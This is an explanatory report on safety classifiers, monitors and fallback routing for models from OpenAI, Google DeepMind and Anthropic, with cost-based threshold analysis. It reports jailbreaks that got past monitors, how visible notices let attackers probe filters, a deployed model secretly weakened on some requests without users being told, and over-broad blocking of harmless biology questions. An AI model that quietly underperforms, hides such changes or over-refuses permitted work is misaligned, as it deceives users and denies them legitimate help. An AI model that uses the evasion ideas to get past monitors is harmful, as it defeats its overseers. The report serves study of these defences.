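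In OpenAI's reported tests for GPT-5, the topic classifier flagged 96% of the biology content (its recall), and 74% of what it flagged was about biology (its precision). The low precision does little harm, since the other 26% only gets an unnecessary check. Errors by the reasoning monitor, which had a recall of 84%, matter more because its output determines what gets blocked.

Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80%, but this isn't a fair estimate of the whole cascade's recall, because the reasoning monitor's hard test set included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Both figures also come from tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitors.

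Attacks on the complete system give a better idea of how the monitor performs. People working through Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, made 28,367 attempts to get biological weapons information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two weren't real violations. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. AISI knew details of the monitor's design that ordinary attackers don't, and OpenAI expected that developing such an attack would trigger enough flags to get an account banned.

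By 2026, OpenAI was using the same two stages for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration error. In OpenAI's own later tests, the safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found.

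The system for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covers biology and cybersecurity. Its first stage now combines an updated version of the older topic classifier with topic classifiers that read activations. If any of them flags the content, the system escalates it to a reasoning model trained to apply OpenAI's safety policy. Escalating on any flag reduces misses. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant content and their misses were independent, only 0.16% would get past both. This rule also leads to more escalations, because each classifier adds its own false positives.

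For some higher-risk uses, Astra also has activation classifiers that detect harmful content rather than a particular topic, which brings OpenAI's design closer to Anthropic's. These classifiers can pause an answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These results measure the generator and the scorers together, so they don't show how much the new first stage contributed.

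### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The paper covers only what users send, so it doesn't test whether a probe can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers' main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

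The simplest probe scores every token and averages the results. If an attacker puts a 100-token request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, about 0.01% of the averaged scores come from the request. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score. A probe that used the highest value of a running average caught 98% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. In a cascade, these false alarms would add a lot of computation, since long prompts take the most computation to check again.

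The design that the researchers selected uses learned weights to take a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a scorer.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
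| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
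| Short questions about cybersecurity | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe had a recall of about 91% on short attacks, the same as Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did better than Flash on known jailbreaks and much worse on attacks rewritten as stories. These results support Anthropic's finding that probes and text scorers make different mistakes, but not the stronger claim that probes are generally harder to fool.

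Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to combine the probe with a language model. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the language model. Anthropic's cascade has no upper threshold, so its probe can't block anything without a second check.

The error costs show why the two thresholds needn't be equally far from the point at which the system would otherwise start blocking. Suppose the second scorer is always right and a check costs k, measured in the same units as errors. A check is worthwhile when k is less than the expected cost of passing the prompt, p · C_FN, and of flagging it, (1 − p) · C_FP. This means that p lies between

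k / C_FN and 1 − k / C_FP.

With the earlier costs of 92 for a miss and 8 for a false positive, and a check that costs 0.4, the system should escalate everything scored between 0.004 and 0.95, instead of blocking everything scored 0.08 or higher. A second scorer that makes mistakes is worth consulting less often, so the real range would be narrower.

The researchers trained their probes on unweighted log loss and accounted for how serious each kind of error is when they chose the thresholds. Their combined measure of error gives the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single false positive. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 false positives.

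On this measure, sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts that the probe scored very high or very low. Flash was also a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Pro is larger and more expensive.

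Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, the cascade would be escalating about 2% of them, so this figure probably describes a different setting from the 8% one. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The saving is much less doubtful, because it follows from how few prompts reach the expensive model.

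Every probe and language model the researchers tested missed some attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks. They also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks designed around a particular defence.

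## What happens to a request after it is flagged?

Once a scorer flags a request, the system can refuse it, pass it to another model, have the same model try again, or send it to a person. Refusing hurts harmless users the most, so Anthropic sends most flagged requests for its strongest models to weaker ones. OpenAI has also had ChatGPT switch models when a user seemed distressed, but it did so to find a more suitable model rather than a less capable one.

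### A rule for three actions

The two-action rule extends easily to a third action, fallback. These costs are invented:

| Action | Cost if the exchange is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 100 |
| Fall back | 1 | 20 |
| Block | 5 | 0 |

Falling back costs a harmless user a little because the weaker model's answer is usually somewhat worse. It costs 20 on a harmful exchange because the weaker model may still give some dangerous help. If the violation probability is p, the expected costs are

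- answer: 100p
- fall back: 1 · (1 − p) + 20p = 1 + 19p
- block: 5 · (1 − p) = 5 − 5p.

Answering and falling back have the same expected loss when 100p = 1 + 19p, so p = 1/81, or about 0.012. Falling back and blocking have the same expected loss when 1 + 19p = 5 − 5p, so p = 1/6, or about 0.167. The system should answer when p is below 0.012, fall back to the weaker model when p is between 0.012 and 0.167, and block when p is higher. For example, at p = 0.03 the expected loss is 3.00 for answering, 1.57 for falling back, and 4.85 for blocking.

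Without a fallback model, the system would fully answer requests that score below 0.048 and block those that score higher. With one, it gives a weaker answer to requests that score between 0.012 and 0.167 and blocks only those above 0.167. Of the requests that get the weaker answer, those below 0.048 would otherwise have been answered in full, and the rest would have been blocked.

If the company decides that harm is ten times as bad as it had thought, the values in the last column become 1,000, 200 and 0, and the cutoffs fall to 0.0012 and 0.020. The scorer still gives the earlier exchange 0.03, but the system now blocks it.

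A more capable generator's answer to a harmful request might carry a loss of 1,000, while the older model's answer still carries a loss of 20. The lower cutoff then falls to 0.0010 but the upper one stays at 0.167, so the system sends requests to the older model much more often and blocks no more than before. Anthropic's treatment of its newest models resembles this pattern.

Fallback is useful only if the second model is much safer than the first and much better than a refusal. If the other losses keep their original values, fallback never has the lowest expected loss when the weaker model's answer to a harmful request has a loss of 80 or more, or when its answer to a harmless request has a loss of 4 or more.

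The figure of 20 may be too high when the public can already use the weaker model. A blocked attacker can put the same question to that model directly, so falling back to it adds little harm. If it adds none, falling back has a lower expected loss than blocking at any p below 1.

### Anthropic's fallbacks in autumn 2026

Anthropic handles a flagged request differently depending on the model and the type of request. Its rules are on the help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The table shows which model answers a flagged request.

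| Type of request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Some frontier-model development, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | No fallback | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None (blocked) | None (blocked) | An Opus model |

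A model can be a suitable fallback in one field but not in another. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects, so it gives Opus 5 much the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8 and lets it answer biology requests flagged on the stronger models. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is itself restricted, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The fallback model has its own safety systems, which may block the request again.

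Attempts to extract reasoning are a form of distillation, in which someone uses a large model's outputs to train another model. The Opus classifiers block prompts that ask for the model's full reasoning word for word, but not questions such as "why did you do that?" Under the three-action rule, one reason to block these prompts is that few harmless users need a verbatim transcript, so a refusal does them little harm. If blocking a harmless user counted as a loss of 1 instead of 5, falling back would have no advantage. But this doesn't explain why the Fable page lists distillation among the requests that fall back, and neither page gives a reason for the difference.

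Suppose someone using Opus 5.5 uploads a toxicology paper and asks for a summary. Because the checks cover files as well as messages, the paper alone can trigger the biology classifier. If it does, the app reruns the request on Opus 5 in the same conversation, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer.

The app then stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the paper is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

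Because the switch persists, a false positive does more harm. If each weaker answer counts as a loss of 1 for a harmless user, five of them equal the loss from the refusal in the example. The notice limits this loss, since a user who knows about the switch can reverse it or start a new conversation.

The same classifiers run when a user turns off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The user can either edit the message and retry or manually send it to a weaker model.

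### What developers see and pay

Fallback is off by default for developers who call Claude from their own software through the API. Unless they set it up, a flagged request returns a refusal rather than an error, so software that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as an answer. In a batch, a refused request is counted as a success, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

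*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how fallback to another model worked when Fable 5 came out. Developers had to include the fallback setting in every request, and it was easy to leave out of requests sent by features such as a retry button. When an application ran several agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal switched models. Sending the same request to the same model again produced another refusal.

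The response named the model that answered, and a marker showed where a switch had happened. Later turns that went straight to the fallback model had no marker, so Bricken and colleagues told developers to check the usage record, which lists every model involved. Developers decide whether to show the switch to their own customers.

If a classifier stopped an answer partway through, the system kept the text already sent and had the weaker model continue from there. This spares a harmless user from starting again, but it also lets a malicious user keep whatever the stronger model wrote before the flag. The fallback therefore depends on the classifier reacting early.

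In June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, it was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier-model development, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates are lowest in the three categories where it charges.

When a safety classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already sent. The customer also pays for the fallback answer from a weaker model, at that model's rates. Anthropic gives a credit towards this second charge because the weaker model can't reuse the first model's stored processing of the conversation.

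Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to try thousands of variations on an attack. But because attacks are rare, most of the people charged may be harmless users who didn't receive an answer.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. When classifiers flagged a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looked like a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal.

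Anthropic made these safeguards broad on purpose. In August, it explained that it had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch the day after launch. The revision Anthropic announced in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

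Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much fallback lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model completes by typing computer commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier triggered fallback and Opus 4.8 finished the task. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs and changes to existing software, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference there.

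If fallbacks caused the whole 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench, the affected trials lost an average of about 18 points, more than three times the overall gap between Mythos and Opus 4.8. The stronger model may have helped most on the tasks that triggered the classifiers, or changing models midway may have caused problems. With only 89 tasks, chance could also explain part of the difference. Still, comparing two models' average scores may understate what a wrongly flagged user loses.

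#### What Anthropic hid

The dispute was about a separate safeguard for requests to help build frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which Anthropic has since revised. The card said that the safeguard would not be visible to users and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model."

In the original card, Anthropic had instead added a fourth action to the routing rule, which was to answer with a deliberately weakened version of Fable itself. The card named three ways to weaken the model's answers. Prompt modification changes the model's instructions. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, here to make the model worse at one kind of work.

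Some news reports described this differently. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and WinBuzzer (2026) describes the safeguard as one against distillation. Anthropic's original wording contradicts both accounts, since it ruled out switching models and listed the safeguard against distillation among the visible ones. The revised system card also confirms that the first version modified the model's capabilities while it was running.

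Two figures for how often the safeguards acted also caused confusion. Anthropic reported that the visible fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figures cover different safeguards and use different units. The first counts a whole session even if it contains only one flag, while the second is a share of traffic.

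#### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Lambert did accept the visible filters as frustrating but intellectually consistent, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He objected to the model becoming less capable without his being told.

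Secrecy is a particular problem for research. Someone who tests Fable on AI engineering can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model's limits or the safeguard. A user may also build on weakened code without knowing that another tool would have done better, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand probing by attackers. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. It called choosing the hidden safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the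 refusal.

The original argument has some merit. If flagged requests trigger a notice, an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. To resist this, the company has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Goldman also quotes a spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers.

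Secrecy is probably least effective against the organisations it was meant to slow down, because a well-funded laboratory could compare Fable's work with another model's and notice that something was wrong. A student would be less likely to check. A false positive also does less damage when the user is notified. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were still good, and the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

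Making the safeguard visible didn't address objections to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that responded to signs of emotional distress. The scorer behind such a router estimates whether the conversation needs a different kind of answer, not the probability of a violation, because being distressed doesn't break any policy.

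In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It could switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. He said the router chose a model for each message, so the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

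According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company had been sending these messages to reasoning models. As of October 2025, they would instead go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained this faster model for such conversations and wanted people to get helpful answers sooner. It also expected the changes, which mental health experts had guided, to help ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people to crisis services.

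Anthropic's fallback protects other people by giving the user less capability, whereas OpenAI's router is supposed to give the user a better answer. This difference changes the harms to weigh in the three-action rule. If the second model is better for someone in distress, sending that person to it does less harm than leaving the original model to answer. The main drawback is for users who aren't in distress and preferred the model they had chosen.

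Many of those users objected. The Decoder reported complaints that the system was patronising and blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. One user's tests suggested that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own personality or awareness often triggered a switch. Users also identified "gpt-5-chat-safety" as one of the models that messages were routed to. These findings came from outside OpenAI and don't show how often the router made mistakes across all traffic.

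The objection about consent was strongest among people who used GPT-4o, an older model that some had become attached to. They had picked one model and got answers from another. OpenAI also switches models for hard questions without asking, and Turley compared the two practices. But a user who wants a difficult sum solved probably doesn't care which model does it, while someone having a personal conversation may care a great deal about a sudden change of tone.

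Naming the model only when users ask is weak disclosure, because they must first suspect a switch. The router also decides message by message, so the model that answers their question may not be the one that wrote the earlier reply. A label on each answer, like the one in the Claude app, would avoid both problems. A small label naming the model needn't mention distress, whereas a prominent warning might feel like a rebuke to someone in distress.

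OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the destinations it described in October 2025 may no longer apply.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table compares four responses to a flag. In regeneration, the system discards a flagged answer and has the same model write another.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What a malicious user can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing from this request, except the knowledge that it failed |
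| Fallback | Some quality, perhaps for the rest of the conversation | The weaker model's answer, plus any text the stronger model had already sent |
| Regeneration | Time, and the answer too if the system flags every attempt | Another chance that the scorer misses a violation |
| Human review | Time and privacy | Nothing if the review comes before the answer, or everything if it comes after |

Refusal is the safest response to a single request, but it doesn't stop the user from trying again or going elsewhere. Its advantage over falling back to a weaker model is small when that model is already public. The system card reports that Fable 5 with fallback performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, so an attacker whose requests trigger the classifiers gains little from using Fable.

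Regenerating a flagged answer works well when the generator occasionally answers an innocent question badly, since the next answer will probably be fine. It is dangerous when the request is designed to produce harmful answers, because the system retries on the attacker's behalf. Suppose a jailbreak makes 99% of the generator's answers harmful, and the scorer catches 95% of those. If the system refuses after the first flag, the attacker gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. With up to ten independent attempts, this rises to 38%. The risk is lower if the scorer tends to catch or miss all answers to the same request.

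Regeneration also doesn't help a user whose question triggered the flag, because the question stays the same. Limiting the system to one retry, followed by fallback or refusal, would keep most of the benefit of regeneration for accidental errors.

Human review can correct a scorer's mistakes, but it is slow. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing the 500 flags that Anthropic's latest cascade would raise in a million exchanges would take about 42 hours. Reviewing 5% of a million sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable's visible fallbacks, would take more than 4,000 hours. A company can therefore use people to review a narrow set of serious cases, but not every request that a broad classifier flags.

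The harm to privacy depends on what reviewers do with what they read. When OpenAI's systems detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's linked account, trained reviewers assess the case, and OpenAI may then notify the parents. These alerts could save lives, but a mistaken one could needlessly reveal private matters to a parent. OpenAI says these notifications are rare and include only the information needed to protect the teenager.

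Reviewing past conversations can also reveal attacks that aren't visible in any single exchange, but the company has to keep those conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. It logs each time an employee reads the data, and it says it won't train on it. Keeping the data gives investigators time to connect related requests and ban an account, though they can't take back an answer the user has already received.

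## Which policy changes can be made without retraining the generator?

Without retraining the generator, a company can change how much risk it accepts, who may ask for what, and what counts as a violation. To change how good answers read, it usually needs another generator or more training.

| What the company changes | Example | What it has to edit |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Flag toxin questions at a p of 0.01 instead of 0.02 | A threshold |
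| Who is asking | Let a verified toxicology laboratory ask questions that other users can't | The routing rule |
| What counts as a violation | Stop treating questions about blood tests as dangerous biology | The scorer's training labels, or the written policy that a scorer reads |
| How a good answer should read | Explain medical risks in plainer, warmer language | The generator |

### Accepting more or less risk

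Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a set of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A company can enlarge such a margin by lowering the classifiers' blocking threshold, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did that or trained the classifiers to flag more requests.

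A wide margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise cuts the scorer's estimated odds of a violation to a tenth of their original value. A harmful request that would have scored 0.50 now scores 0.09, so it gets past a threshold of 0.20 but not one of 0.02. A milder request falls from 0.10 to 0.011 and gets past both thresholds, but answering it probably gives an attacker little help. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 up to the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind.

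### Why a threshold can't repair a changed definition

Suppose a company launches a model with a scorer trained to flag all biology, then decides to allow everyday medical questions while still blocking virology. The scorer gives a harmless question about a blood test 0.97, because it is obviously biology, and gives a dangerous virology question phrased in chemical terms 0.93. A threshold of 0.95 would block only the blood-test question, and any threshold high enough to allow that question would also allow the virology one.

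A scorer ranks exchanges by how likely they are to break the policy it learned. A threshold only splits that ranking in two, and the usual calibration methods change the scores without changing the ranking. A new policy definition usually requires a different ranking, but a new threshold may come close enough if the change only makes the policy stricter or looser on the same scale, for instance by allowing slightly more technical detail.

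Changing the threshold also works poorly when the company forbids something new. Sharma and colleagues trained their chemistry classifier to score requests about other crimes as harmless. To catch malware requests with this classifier, the company would have to lower the threshold almost to zero, which would block nearly everything else too.

Anthropic had to train a new cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By June 30, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its safety benefit may have been small,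 because Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

### Different rules for different users

Facts about a user change the prior, the probability of a violation before the system reads the request. Suppose requests to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) are 50 times as common among violations as among harmless exchanges, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. The system multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, as in the correction for rare violations.

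If one in 1,000 exchanges with unverified users is a violation, the odds become 50/999 and p is 0.048. If the rate among verified security professionals is one in 100,000, the odds become 50/99,999 and p is 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.02, the system flags the request from an unverified user and answers the same request from a verified one. The company could get the same result by keeping the scores unchanged and raising the threshold for verified users to 0.67.

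The likelihood ratio may also differ between the groups. Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems, so writing exploits is part of the job. An exploit request from a tester is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation, and using the general ratio of 50 would make p too high. The company has to measure how often users in each group break the policy and how well the scorer works for that group.

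Stolen accounts can undo the benefit of verification. Suppose thieves control one verified account in 1,000, use it as much as its owner would, and break the policy in a tenth of their exchanges. They would produce one violation per 10,000 exchanges from verified accounts, ten times the rate assumed for verified users. This is a good reason to check an applicant's security as well as their identity.

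Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on October 6, 2026, describes three levels of access for security work, which replaced a single level.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
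| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of testing work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

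Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology gets the same treatment as anyone else. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its customers' systems needs separate approval.

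An administrator turns on the access for particular workspaces or roles, so the same employee could have an exploit request blocked in one workspace and answered in another. Anthropic keeps the data to monitor for misuse and can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology-related work. According to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5, this access is only for internal research and development. On the same page, Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but doesn't list them. Unverified users may therefore also be treated differently from one another without knowing why.

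OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. At the launch in September 2026, it planned to limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version refuses advanced requests, and OpenAI's launch post said a programme called Daybreak would expand access under less restrictive safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more strictly when a user is flagged as high risk, so it can change who gets the flag without any training. Changing what the model refuses those users could take more training.

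### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the next pair also share a model. Mythos is still open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about an earlier scheme for selected partners, had already set out a plan to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities through the Cyber Verification Program.

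The safeguards made little difference on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

With this arrangement, Anthropic does not need to train a second generator for vetted customers. But someone who gets past Fable's scorers can use the same capabilities as a Mythos customer, except for anything the model itself refuses to do.

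A rule based on who is asking also requires the company to know the relevant fact about the user. The June export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### The August 2026 biology revision

Anthropic announced the replacement for Fable 5's very broad biology classifier on August 7, 2026. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. After retraining the classifier, it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The announcement describes no change to Fable itself.

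The new classifier lets users ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and biology they are studying, and lets healthcare professionals get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic reports that the revised classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. A higher threshold could not have done that, and it might have let through virology questions that the old classifier scored lower than questions about blood tests. The company's diagram of the revision nevertheless resembles a change of threshold, because it shows a boundary moving along a line from harmful to harmless requests.

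In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by 85%, but false positives may have fallen by a different amount. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 50 of which should still be blocked, and the new one flags 150. If those 150 include all 50, false positives fall from 950 to 100, or by 89%. If they include only 20 of the 50, there are 130 false positives, and the new classifier misses 30 dangerous requests that the old one caught. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks, if any, came from missing more dangerous requests.

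Whether a flag counts as a false positive also depends on the policy in force. At launch, Anthropic meant to block almost all biology, so the classifier worked as intended when it flagged a question about proteins, but the same flag was an error under the later policy.

Anthropic's help page for Fable gives August 6 as the date of the update on the company's own apps and developer platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the meantime, customers could be using the same generator under different biology policies, depending on where they bought access.

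### Scorers that read the policy

A company can change its policy without retraining the scorer if the scorer takes the policy as input along with each exchange. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the written text. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with 20 and 120 billion parameters, take both the policy and the content as input and write out their reasoning about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating, check which posts the model misclassifies, and revise the rule.

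OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI can now change a policy on live traffic faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a model with a stricter policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and about 32% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. The figures look low partly because the test is strict. If a model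 judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say whether the policies were new to the models, so the test doesn't show how well they handle an unfamiliar rule.

Shieldstral, from July 2026, is a 3-billion-parameter scorer that turns every policy into a yes/no question. Its input has an instruction, which can set how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model computes raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" as its next token. The safety score is

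s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which equals σ(z_yes − z_no). If "yes" has a raw score 3 higher than "no", s is 0.95.

The model's developers trained it on the same text with different questions so that its answers would depend on the question. For example, a message urging someone to set fire to an occupied house is labelled "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a related category. A scorer that had learned only to recognise unsafe text would get one of the two wrong.

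The developers then tested the model on 52 detailed categories designed separately from the training categories. Some test items were harmful but broke a different rule than the one being asked about. For example, a text about kidnapping came with a question about physical violence, and the correct answer was "no". *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3 on this test, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On a separate validation set, a version trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1 and missed 54% of violations. Adding examples written by a language model raised the F1 to 84.4, and merging the weights of several trained versions raised it to 88.7.

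None of the 52 categories matched a training category exactly, but ten of the twelve broad groups they belonged to had a loose counterpart in training, so the categories were only partly new. The test also used one short question for each category. A rule such as "block virology except for clinical diagnosis, and allow textbook material" would be harder, and the results don't show whether either model could apply it reliably.

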